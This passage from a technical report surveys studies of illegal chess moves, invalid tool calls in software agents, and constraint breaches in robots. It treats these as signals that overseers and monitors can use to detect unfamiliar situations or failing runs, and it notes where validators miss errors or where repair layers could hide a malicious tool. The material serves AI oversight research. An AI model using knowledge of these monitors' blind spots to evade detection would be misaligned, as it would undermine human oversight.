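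Part of this success comes from general preferences for certain moves, so the researchers also used a stricter test. They compared the same two moves on a pair of boards, where one move was legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignored the position could never prefer the legal move on both. The models trained without checks did so in 65% to 78% of pairs, so they had inferred a good deal about how to escape check. The other models did so in 93% to 97% of pairs.

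A small amount of extra training can also remove the warning in one kind of situation but not in another. Marosi and Antal further trained their smallest model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability of a legal reply to new knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%.

### A chess model that mostly obeys the rules

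Mészáros and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about rule-following than Pleiss and colleagues did. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million chess positions, each labeled with Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions are legal because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become another piece.

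The researchers then tested the model on positions of these excluded types and on several other kinds of unfamiliar board. They did not force its moves to be legal.

| Type of board | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
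| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The last row comes from boards designed to be extreme, where White has a king, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and Black has only a king. The model still moved legally nine times out of ten, although it could not have memorized anything similar. The researchers see this as evidence that it had learned how the pieces move and could apply that knowledge to new boards.

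The model's choice of moves was much less robust than its rule-following. Agreement with a single engine move can underestimate quality when several moves are good. In the shuffled starting positions, for example, 85% to 89% of the model's moves were among Stockfish's ten best. On the boards with many knights and rooks, only 14% were, although the model still largely followed the rules.

Marosi and Antal found the reverse. Their models often broke the rules in an unfamiliar situation but ranked the legal moves well, so rule-following and good judgment can fail separately.

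#### Rates in complete games

The relative increase in the same chess model's illegal moves was also a usable warning. The model broke the rules in 0.08% of its moves in standard chess, 0.64% in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start shuffled, and 4.04% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. The rate in Horde was about 50 times the rate in standard chess, although 96% of the moves in Horde were legal.

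The model also scored lower in the variants where it made more illegal moves. In tournaments against weakened chess engines, it won 61% of the possible points in standard chess, 36% in Chess960 and 15% in Horde. The comparison is rough because the Horde engine was a different program.

### Why the two studies differ

The chess transformer was trained on hundreds of millions of examples solely to map positions to moves, while the language models learned chess as one subject among many. The language models could also give an answer that contained no readable move, whereas the chess transformer always chose from a fixed list of 1,968 possible moves.

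The studies also used different boards. Most of the unfamiliar boards that Mészáros and colleagues used differ from ordinary chess in only one respect, such as an extra queen. The random positions of Pleiss and colleagues break almost every familiar pattern at once. The boards with many knights and rooks are comparably strange, but White can never be in check on them, because Black has only a king and a king cannot attack another king. These boards therefore leave out check, the condition that caused most of the language models' violations.

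In both studies, many of the errors involve the same rule, which forbids any move that leaves one's own king under attack. All of the chess transformer's illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles broke this rule by moving a *pinned* piece, one that shields its king from an attacker. This happened in only 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece. Unlike the rule for how a knight moves, this rule depends on the whole board. These errors fit the conjecture that agents break complicated rules before simple ones when the situation changes.

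Good evidence supports the optimistic interpretation for piece movement in a model with extensive chess training, and the pessimistic one for general language models that answer with little reasoning. Comparing the two kinds of model directly would require them to play on the same boards, and Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing specialized chess transformers on strange positions like theirs.

### Game phase and complexity

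In complete games, the familiarity of a position and the difficulty of finding a legal move can have opposite effects on the rate of illegal moves. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), 13 language models played more than 800 games against each other and against simple chess programs. Illegal moves made up 5.4% of all attempts in the first 40 moves, 3.2% in the next 40 and less than 2% after that. Openings are the most familiar part of chess, so if unfamiliarity were the only factor, the rate would have risen as games went on.

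The researchers attribute the decline in the illegal-move rate to simpler positions. The rate was 5.5% with 24 or more pieces on the board and 1.6% with fewer than 12. It was 4.8% when the player had more than 30 legal moves and 2% to 3% when the player had fewer.

Some of the decline could also come from weak models dropping out. A model that repeatedly failed to produce a legal move forfeited the game. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, the weakest, made illegal moves in 43.5% of its attempts and lost after four moves on average, so almost all of its many violations fell in the early phase. A fair comparison would follow the same models through all phases.

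*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of complexity across tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. Language models rarely made illegal moves in the simple games but did so more often in chess, although the prompt listed the legal moves in each game. Chess is well known, so its complexity is a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity.

An overseer should therefore compare an agent's violation rate with its usual rate in situations of similar complexity. Otherwise, the overseer could mistake an ordinary but crowded chess position for a distribution shift, or miss a strange position with few pieces.

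#### Listing the legal moves

The harness, the program that prompts the model and reads its answers, can change the violation rate more than the position does. Liu and colleagues ran several models with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt. Format errors are answers from which the program could not extract a move.

| Model | Illegal moves, no list | Illegal moves, with list | Format errors, no list | Format errors, with list |
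|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.4% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2% | 0.5% | 38.5% | 31.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 8.7% | 0.3% | 16.9% | 2.1% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current ones, but the list had a large effect on every model. With a list, the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal, so a count of illegal moves is a much weaker measure of how well it understands the position. In the same study, the list did not make the models play well, and no language model won a game against Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of an average human amateur.

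The four models also differ in their mix of format errors and illegal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced far more format errors than illegal moves, and DeepSeek-V3 without a list did the reverse. A combined error rate would hide this difference.

#### Losing track of the board

In *ChessArena*'s blindfold mode, a model sees only the moves so far and must work out the board position from them. Liu and colleagues used the same positions as in the ordinary modes, so any change in the violation rate comes from the missing board. In tests that gave no list of legal moves, hiding the board lowered the share of legal moves from 90.7% to 43.6% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking and from 98.0% to 86.9% for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

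The reasoning models' illegal moves were associated with longer conversation histories. DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after 72 turns on average and its illegal ones after 112. When asked to write out the board in 100 such cases, it succeeded in 5. Its illegal moves were a useful sign that it had lost track of the game, but they could occur even when the position was not unusual.

GPT-4.1 showed no such sign. Its share of legal moves was 71.6% with the board and 72.7% without it, while the share of its moves that were among Stockfish's top three fell from 29.3% to 20.2%. In many of its blindfold answers, it moved the same piece as on the previous turn, which kept its violation rate steady even though it was no longer tracking the game.

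## Invalid tool calls in software agents

A software agent's tools can become unfamiliar when a developer renames or merges them. Invalid tool calls are more common when tools or libraries are unfamiliar, at least in small models and in models that cannot look anything up. Invalid calls are a much weaker sign that a run will fail than that the tools are unfamiliar, because successful agents also make many invalid calls and then correct them.

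### A household with new tools

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's tools but not its tasks. They converted the text commands of ALFWorld, the simulated household, into calls to 13 tools, so that "go to drawer 1" became `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,553 tasks with these tools and tested it on 274 others.

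A mild change gave every tool and argument a new name, as in `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A stronger change also merged the 13 tools into five, so to reach the drawer the agent had to write `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt described the new tools both times, so the agent had the information it needed to call them correctly.

The researchers trained three versions of the agent, which differed in how much the harness told them. Each version kept the same kind of harness in the test. After the stronger change, the results were as follows:

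| What the harness provided | Malformed calls | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 81.2% | 47.8 points |
| The same, plus a list of usable tools at every step | 75.1% | 45.2 points |
| Detailed descriptions, the list, and the object the agent is carrying | 4.3% | 17.3 points |

The agent with one-line descriptions had performed about as well as the others on the original tools and had also handled the mild change, so a malformed-call rate of 81% would have been a clear sign that something was new.

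Some of the malformed calls differed from the old calls. One agent wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which matches neither the old tool nor the new one. Another wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, using a permitted value of the new `action` argument as if it were the name of a tool. Listing the usable tools at every step barely helped, whereas in chess a list of legal moves almost eliminated illegal ones. The tool list contained only names, so the agent still had to build the call, whereas a chess model could copy a complete move from its list.

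The third agent mastered the new format, but 34.9% of its well-formed calls were inadmissible, such as an attempt to take an object from a closed fridge. Its overall violation rate was therefore

$$v = 0.043 + 0.957 \times 0.349 \approx 0.38.$$

The agent's success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%, but an overseer who counted only malformed calls would have seen a rate of 4% and might have concluded that the agent was coping. The change of tools probably didn't cause all of the inadmissible calls, since agents in ALFWorld also attempt some impossible actions with familiar tools.

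These results only partly support the conjecture that agents break complicated rules before simple ones. The third agent fits the conjecture, because it kept to the format and broke the rules that depend on the state of the household. The other two broke the format, which was what had changed. An overseer who doesn't know what will change next has to count violations of both the format and the state-dependent rules.

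#### How training affects the rise

Training on one set of tools can leave an agent worse at using another. When Kim and colleagues trained the model with a different learning method and one-line descriptions, it completed 2.7% of tasks after the stronger change, compared with 13.5% without any of this training. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that training against tool errors can strengthen old habits.

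Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training the same small model to use tools. One copy learned by imitating correct examples. The other learned by reinforcement learning, trying calls and receiving a reward for correct answers in the right format. They then measured the share of invalid calls under several changes. In one, they replaced the tools' names with random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`, so that only the descriptions showed what each tool did. In another, they kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it.

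The imitation-trained agent's share of invalid calls rose sharply under both changes, and the problem grew as training went on. The other agent made fewer errors throughout. Invalid calls can therefore be a much stronger warning in one agent than in another with the same underlying model, so an overseer would have to measure each agent separately.

A call to the forbidden tool still has the right format, so a basic validator would miss it.

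Lv and colleagues reduced the problem by adding altered tools and unexpected tool responses to the training examples. With the forbidden tool, the imitation-trained agent's accuracy had been 50.4 points lower than in familiar conditions. After the new training, the gap was 4.1 points.

### Smaller changes to an interface

Most updates to real tools are less drastic than merging 13 tools into five. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) studied changes that don't affect what a tool does. They added outdated examples to tool descriptions, renamed arguments, and added tools with similar descriptions to the list. To check that such changes are realistic, they examined 11 entries from the official change logs of the software companies Notion and Stripe. Nine resembled one of the three types, and two were larger redesigns.

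They tested Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the request is spread over a group conversation, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which consists of single requests. Each task required one tool call. Of the tasks that the model had solved with the original interface, the changes caused it to fail 22 on DICE-BENCH and 45 on the Berkeley leaderboard. A validator that checked only the tool name, the required arguments and their structure could detect 20 of the 22 DICE-BENCH failures and all 45 Berkeley failures.

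The published totals also allow a comparison with the model's other failures, which are mostly tasks it could not solve in the first place:

| | DICE-BENCH | Berkeley tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by the changes | 22 | 45 |
| Of these, visible to the validator | 20 (91%) | 45 (100%) |
| Other failures | 63 | 39 |
| Of these, visible to the validator | 43 (68%) | 28 (72%) |

Failures caused by a new interface were thus more likely than ordinary failures to appear as invalid calls, which supports using invalid calls as a warning. But ordinary failures also produced many invalid calls. On DICE-BENCH, the interface changes caused only 20 of the 63 calls that the validator rejected, so a single rejected call is weak evidence of a new interface.

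#### Which changes caused the failures

On DICE-BENCH, adding one similar tool lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for renamed arguments. All three changes together lowered it by 5.0.

This is partly because every DICE-BENCH task originally came with exactly one tool, so the model never had to choose. When it was given a choice, it often left out the tool's name. A validator easily detects a missing name, but a model that always names a tool might instead have picked the wrong one, which a format check cannot detect.

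The small effect of renamed arguments agrees with Kim and colleagues' results, in which the agent adapted to new names but not to a new structure. It also agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that new argument names cause fewer errors than new tool names. A violation count would probably miss many small updates, but these seem to do little harm.

#### Repairing invalid calls

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the validator to repair calls as well as detect them. Their repair layer works in three steps:

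1. The validator checks the call and lists what is wrong with it.
2. If the call names no tool, the model chooses one from the visible list.
3. The model receives the task, the tool's definition, the faulty call and the list of errors, and gets one chance to correct the call.

The repairs recovered 19 of the 22 failures on DICE-BENCH and 33 of the 45 on the Berkeley tasks. Overall accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the Berkeley tasks. In a separate comparison, asking the model again without information about the error raised accuracy by 1.4 and 2.0 points, so most of the benefit came from that information. The repairs increased the number of tokens by about a third on DICE-BENCH and by almost half on the Berkeley tasks.

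The results depend heavily on the model. The layer recovered only 1 of 11 failures by Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, because the model so often failed to name any tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, lost only 2.5 points to the interface changes, so the layer had little to repair.

A repair layer can also hide the warning if the log keeps only the corrected calls. The researchers point out that it could hide an attack in the same way if someone adds a malicious tool to the list.

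### Unfamiliar libraries

Software libraries allow a more direct test of familiarity, because researchers can count how often a function appears in public code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) wrote 622 short programming tasks that each required one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models. They considered a call valid if it fitted the required function's definition.

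| Model | Invalid calls, common functions (over 100 occurrences) | Less common (11–100) | Rare (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 21.3% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 9.8% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 11.2% | 42.7% | 75.3% |

GPT-4o's rate was about ten times as high for rare functions as for common ones. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the levels are weak evidence about current models. The percentages also include calls to real functions that were wrong for the task, which an ordinary validator would accept.

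In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap between public libraries and private code. They gave four small code models 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. The models invented 12.75% of calls to public libraries and 85.25% of calls to functions that existed only within the project.

Those models could not have known the private functions, because the snippets did not show them. The comparison therefore measures missing information as much as unfamiliarity. Even with the valid functions in the prompt, the models still invented 44% of the project-specific calls. These remaining errors are closer to the failure in ALFWorld, where the agents were given the right definitions but did not follow them.

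Documentation can remove much of the effect of a function's rarity. When Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, a small model, the name and arguments of the correct function, the share of its calls that were valid rose from 41.8% to 86.8% across all tasks. But when the model used a search tool that found the right entry only half the time, its share of valid calls to common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%. An invalid call to a familiar function might therefore come from a misleading search result.

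Unlike the models in these two studies, a coding agent can open the library's files before calling a function, so its rate of invented calls depends partly on how often it checks the files first.

### Invented medical codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no connection between rarity and invention in newer models. The study had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalog of clinical terms. A program can check whether a code exists by looking it up.

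Without access to the catalog, the models invented between 11% and 19% of their codes. The researchers counted how often each medical concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries and compared this with how often the models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.039, so frequency explained about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the exact words in the text had no detectable effect.

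This result contradicts the library studies less than it may seem to. Jain and colleagues counted functions in code that resembles the models' training data. Born and colleagues counted concepts in hospital records, and a disease that doctors mention daily may have a numerical code that rarely appears in public text. A linear correlation can also miss a relationship when a few concepts are far more common than the rest. Still, an overseer of a medical coding system could not use invented codes to find unusual patients, since common conditions produced invented codes almost as often as rare conditions did.

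The models almost stopped inventing codes when they had to choose from five real ones found by a search. GPT-5.2 invented none, and each Claude model invented one. The models' labels still overlapped less than 15% with the correct annotations, compared with 50% for a specialized program. The harness had prevented violations without correcting the models' misunderstandings, as the lists of legal chess moves had.

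### Comparing failed and successful coding runs

Whether invalid calls predict failure is a separate question from whether they accompany unfamiliar tools. The largest body of evidence comes from *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in existing software. The agent failed in 3,560 of these runs and succeeded in 838.

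Shan and colleagues looked for tool calls that relied on something false about the environment, such as a file that didn't exist. In one example, the agent tried to import `DVC` from a package called `dvc`, which exists but contains nothing by that name. A program selected candidates from error messages, and two researchers then checked each one against the state of the files when the call was made. They confirmed 9,595 invalid calls among about 120,800 actions.

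At least one invalid call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs were therefore about 1.4 times as likely as successful ones to contain an invalid call. This *likelihood ratio* ($46.6 / 32.3 \approx 1.4$) makes an invalid call a weak signal of failure. In this collection, 86% of runs with an invalid call failed, compared with 81% of all runs.

#### The effect of run length

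Even this small difference may come from the length of the runs. Failed runs contained about 30 actions on average and successful ones about 16, so failed runs had almost twice as many opportunities for an error. Suppose every action had the same chance of being the first invalid one, and that chance produced the observed 32.3% in runs of 16.1 actions. In runs of 30.1 actions, the expected share would be

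$$1 - (1 - 0.323)^{30.1/16.1} \approx 0.52.$$

The actual share in failed runs was lower, at 46.6%. This calculation is rough because it treats all runs in a group as equally long, but it shows that the share of runs with an error is a poor basis for comparison. Shan and colleagues found the same gap when they looked only at bugs that had both a failed and a successful run. Harder bugs are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the difference in run length remains.

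#### Errors per action

Dividing the published error counts by the number of actions corrects for length:

| Type of error | Per 100 actions, failed runs | Per 100 actions, successful runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool-call format | 1.12 | 0.10 | 10.8 |
| Wrong path in an editor command | 2.93 | 2.37 | 1.2 |
| Missing module or package | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.1 |
| Missing function or other name in code | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
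| Wrong path when running a command | 0.57 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Wrong editor state, such as no open file | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| All errors | 8.16 | 6.19 | 1.3 |

Only format errors, which this report calls malformed actions, were much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Without them, the overall ratio falls from 1.3 to under 1.2. Inadmissible actions occurred far more often than malformed ones but were hardly a sign of failure.

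The ratio of 10.8 needs caution because all 1,220 format errors came from 101 runs, about 12 per affected run. Successful runs contained only 14 format errors, so at most 14 of the 101 runs succeeded and at least 87 failed. If 14 did succeed, format errors appeared in 2.4% of failed runs and 1.7% of successful ones, a ratio of about 1.5. If all 14 errors came from a single successful run, the ratio would be above 20. The data are consistent with a few agents getting stuck repeating a badly formed call. An alarm based on repeated format errors would then catch some failures with few false alarms, but it would miss the roughly 97% of failed runs that contained no format errors.

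#### How a validator can distort the comparison

Shan and colleagues built a validator, also called StateMirror, that checks calls before they run. It extracts the assumptions behind a call, such as "this file exists", and tests them against the files without executing anything. On 2,508 labeled actions from four coding agents, 94% of the calls it flagged were invalid, and it found 72% of all invalid calls. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models that judged the same actions found 53% of the invalid calls and typically took almost 18 seconds per action.

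The validator found 86% of the invalid calls in the test set's failed SWE-agent runs but only 53% of those in successful runs. Many of the errors it missed involved temporary files or properties that exist only while a program is running. If invalid calls were equally common in both groups, an overseer relying on this validator would still count about 1.6 times as many in the failed runs. That distortion is larger than most of the real differences in the table.

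### Errors as a way of exploring

Many invalid calls are harmless because trying something is often the quickest way to find out whether it works. Suppose an agent wants to open a file and has a guess about where it is. Listing the folder first and then opening the file takes two steps. Guessing takes one step if the guess is right, and $1 + r$ steps if it is wrong, where $r$ is the number of extra steps needed to recover. If the guess is right with probability $p$, guessing takes fewer steps on average when

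$$1 + r(1 - p) < 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

In the runs that Shan and colleagues studied, agents that recovered from an invalid call typically took 3 steps to recover. With $r = 3$, guessing is worthwhile if the agent is right more than two times in three. Almost a third of an efficient agent's guesses could therefore fail, and a validator would count each failure as a violation even though the agent's strategy was sensible.

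An agent has to guess more often, and guesses wrong more often, in a project it doesn't know, so its violation rate rises. A person working in an unfamiliar codebase would likewise mistype some paths and import some modules that don't exist. But the agent also learns something about the project from each error message, which helps explain how invalid calls could reveal unfamiliarity without predicting failure.

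Exploration is riskier when a call can change something outside the agent's workspace. Trying to open a missing file wastes a few seconds, while guessing the account number for a bank transfer could cost money. An overseer could reasonably ignore a limited number of errors like the missing file, but treat a single guessed account number as a reason to stop the agent.

### Reacting to errors

An agent's response to an error separates failed runs from successful ones much better than the error itself. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 runs in which agents worked through a command line, for instance to set up a server or repair a software repository. The agents succeeded in 610 of them. The runs covered 89 tasks and came from seven models combined with three harnesses. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators read every failed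 run, with a language model first drafting the labels.

Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so their presence alone did not predict the outcome. Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Among runs with error signs, the agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, counting responses made before the failure became irreversible. The agent therefore ignored every sign about eight times as often in failed runs (63% against 8%).

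That ratio probably overstates what an overseer could achieve. The annotators judged responses after the fact, and in failed runs they counted only responses before the point of no return, typically around step 12. Successful runs had no such cutoff, so their agents had longer to respond. Judging whether an agent has responded to an error also requires reading the run, while a validator only checks a call. A program could use a cruder test, such as whether the agent repeats an identical call after an error message.

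#### Signs that come too late

In many failed runs, the first visible sign of trouble appeared after the agent could no longer recover. In a typical failed run, the decisive mistake occurred at step 7 and the first visible sign appeared at about step 16. The agent typically had only one step after the mistake in which it could still have recovered. Some runs failed without showing any error.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether another language model could detect the problem sooner by reading unfinished runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified a run as already lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it identified only 18% of lost runs when given only the task name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. Adding the requirements helped most with mistakes that can't be detected without them, such as forgotten instructions.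 An ordinary validator would miss these mistakes too.

The causes of the decisive mistakes help explain why they were hard to see. In 31% of failed runs, the agent had acted on a false assumption, and in another 15% it had neglected a stated requirement. Early in one run, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which means that the sudo program is missing, and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. It then used valid commands to create the folder in the wrong place.

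Many agents kept going after a run was lost. In 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the same approach, typically for another 17 steps. In 24%, it mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, typically for 21 steps. An alarm that detected such repetition would usually come too late to rescue the task, but it could still save the remaining time and money.

#### How often agents recover

Recovery also depends on how clearly the error message explains the problem. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three commercial coding agents turn 33 website designs into working code. A language model then extracted 590 errors from 96 runs and recorded whether the agent had corrected each one.

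| Type of error | Number | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 419 | 66% |
| Error in version control | 64 | 75% |
| Syntax error in code | 33 | 91% |
| Missing or conflicting library | 28 | 79% |
| Failed build | 11 | 100% |
| Wrong configuration | 6 | 17% |
| All errors, including rarer types | 590 | 70% |

Syntax and build errors come with precise messages, often including a line number, and agents corrected nearly all of them. Configuration errors come with vague messages, and agents corrected only one of six, though six cases are too few for a firm conclusion. An overseer could give more weight to errors that agents seldom correct, or to ordinary errors that go uncorrected for unusually long. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, successful recoveries typically took 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

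The agent with the lowest share of failed tool calls was not the one that finished the job most often. Claude Code had 7.3% of its calls fail and put a website online in 27 of 32 runs. Gemini CLI had 8.4% fail but published a site in all 30 runs, although judges rated its sites lower on average. Codex had 9.4% fail and published a site in 21 of 34 runs. Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, and Codex also lacked an automatic check that the other two had.

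Not all of these failed calls were the agent's fault, since they included timeouts and denied permissions. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) made tools unreliable while leaving at least one way to solve each task. In some cases the software between agent and tool dropped or renamed an argument, so a correct call arrived malformed. Among 12 models, the best solved 51% of all tasks with unreliable tools and 35% of those with damaged calls. In an error log kept at the tool's end, such failures would look like the agent's mistakes. A validator would avoid this problem by checking each call as the agent proposed it.

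### Whether fewer invalid calls mean more success

Shan and colleagues tested whether preventing invalid calls would help SWE-agent complete more tasks, as it should if those calls caused failures. On 79 tasks in which the agent had made invalid calls, a validator blocked each invalid call it recognized and told the agent what was wrong. The agent then corrected 98% of the flagged calls. The runs took 16% less time and used 12% fewer tokens, but the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

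Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, obtained a similar result with a broader set of problems, including repeated searches and ignored error messages. Their software monitored SWE-agent during 90 bug-fixing tasks and inserted a short reminder or more detailed advice when it detected such behavior. When an intervention was justified and targeted a longer unproductive stretch, the agent made a real change of approach in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. Short reminders worked best overall. However, the agent fixed about as many bugs as it did without help.

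The repair layer of Chattopadhyay and colleagues raised accuracy by as much as 22 points, but each of their tasks consisted of a single call, so an invalid call meant a failed task. In a run of 30 steps, the agent usually gets an error message and another try, so a validator mostly saves it a retry. An invalid call therefore deserves more attention from an overseer when the agent has only one chance to get it right.

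## Constraint breaches in robots and vehicles

In the physical world, a constraint breach can itself be the harm, so a monitor that counts only completed breaches warns too late. A robot arm that swings too fast near a person may have injured someone by the time a program records its speed, whereas a software agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message and can try again. A monitor for physical systems therefore has to track either commands that a validator rejects or a shrinking distance to a limit.

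Robots also commit fewer violations of other kinds. A controller usually outputs a list of numbers, such as target positions for the joints, and the motors can attempt almost any such list. These lists have no equivalent of a misspelled tool name, so most of the rules that a program can check are limits set by people.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these limits matter more as robots leave the factory. Factories could keep people away from robots and end an incident with an emergency stop button. Developers now want robots that run on large pretrained models to work in homes and restaurants, where people are always close by. Typical software limits cap speed and torque (turning force), or set a virtual fence around the area where the robot may move.

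### The margin to a limit

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements have the form $\mu(s) \ge c$, where $\mu$ is a number computed from the state $s$ and $c$ is a threshold. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe how operators such as "always" and "until" extend these statements over an interval. If $d(s)$ is the distance in meters to the nearest person, the rule "stay at least half a meter away for the next ten seconds" becomes

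$$\square_{[0,10]}\,\bigl(d(s) \ge 0.5\bigr).$$

A true-or-false check changes its answer only when the robot breaks the rule. The language also has a "robustness" function, which measures how comfortably a motion satisfies the rule or how badly it breaks it. At time $t$ the *margin* is the actual distance minus the required one, and the robustness $\rho$ of the whole motion is the smallest margin along the way:

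$$m_t = d(s_t) - 0.5, \qquad \rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 10} m_t.$$

A robot that comes within 0.8 meters of someone has a robustness of 0.3. One that comes within 0.4 meters has a robustness of −0.1 and has broken the rule.

Dividing the margin by the speed at which it shrinks gives the time left before a breach. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from a person and is 1.2 meters away, approaching at 0.5 meters per second, its margin is 0.7 meters and the breach is 1.4 seconds away. An automatic brake can use a warning that short, but a supervisor who first has to look at a screen probably can't.

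The overseer should compare a robot's margin with its usual value at the same stage of the task, because a small margin alone doesn't indicate an unfamiliar situation. A robot that passes someone a cup, for example, has to come close every time. If it normally keeps 20 centimeters of margin while doing so and today keeps 5, something has changed even though the robot has broken no rule.

Some rules offer almost no margin to watch. A car that meets a stopped school bus must stay still until the bus retracts its stop arm:

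$$(\text{speed} \le 0)\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,(\text{arm retracted}),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". A car that will wait correctly and a car that is about to drive off both have a speed of zero, so the measurement is the same for both until the wheels turn.

### Planners that propose impossible skills

In some robots, a language model writes the plan and separately trained skills move the arm. The plan consists of calls such as `Pick(box)`, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a software agent's tool calls. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a tabletop robot whose four skills are pick, place, pull and push. The language model often proposed impossible steps, such as `Pick(table)`. It might also tell the robot to place a dish the robot was not holding.

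The robot's planning software, Text2Motion, screens each step before the robot moves. Every skill has a *Q-function*, a network that estimates the chance of success from the positions of the objects and the details of the planned motion. The training examples included failed calls but no nonsensical ones like `Pick(table)`, so the estimate for that call could be high by accident.

The remedy was to train eight Q-functions for each skill and reject a step when their estimates disagree too much:

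$$\text{reject if}\quad \operatorname{Var}_{i=1,\dots,8}\bigl[Q_i(s,a)\bigr] \ge \epsilon.$$

The eight networks learned from the same examples, so they agree on familiar inputs, but their training doesn't ensure that they agree on unfamiliar ones. To choose the threshold $\epsilon$, Agia generated 100,000 impossible cases for each skill. This took less than an hour because the cases were certain to fail and so didn't need to be simulated. The variance of the networks' estimates was about ten times as high in these cases as in the training examples. The thresholds ranged from 0.06 for pushing to 0.12 for placing. If two networks estimate a 100% chance of success and the other six estimate 0%, the variance is about 0.19, which is high enough to reject the step for any of the four skills. A step still passes if all eight networks make the same mistake, because the variance is then zero.

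This variance check rejects a step as impossible because it is unfamiliar, whereas an overseer who counts violations treats them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. A count of the check's rejections therefore measures disagreement among networks, not broken rules. An ordinary validator could catch both of Agia's examples with a list of movable objects and a record of what the gripper holds. The variance check is more useful for impossible steps that nobody thought to list.

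Text2Motion's test results also show how often a language model can produce unworkable plans. One version of the planner had the language model generate five complete plans and kept those it predicted would reach the goal. In three tasks where the text description contained the necessary information, this version always found such a plan. In three others, the description did not show whether the robot could reach a box or first had to pull it closer with a hook, and no plan qualified in 80% of runs. A planner that checked feasibility after every step found a plan more than 90% of the time.

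The rise from 0% to 80% would have been easy to notice, and it happened before the robot moved. But it came from missing information rather than strange objects, as did the errors of the coding models that invented private functions they had never seen. The tests also covered only ten arrangements of each task and used OpenAI models that are several generations old.

### Overrides by a safety filter

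A *safety filter* is a program between a controller and the motors that replaces any command beyond a limit with a permitted one. If the speed limit near people is 0.25 meters per second and the controller requests 0.40, the filter sends 0.25. The *override rate* is the share of commands that the filter changes:

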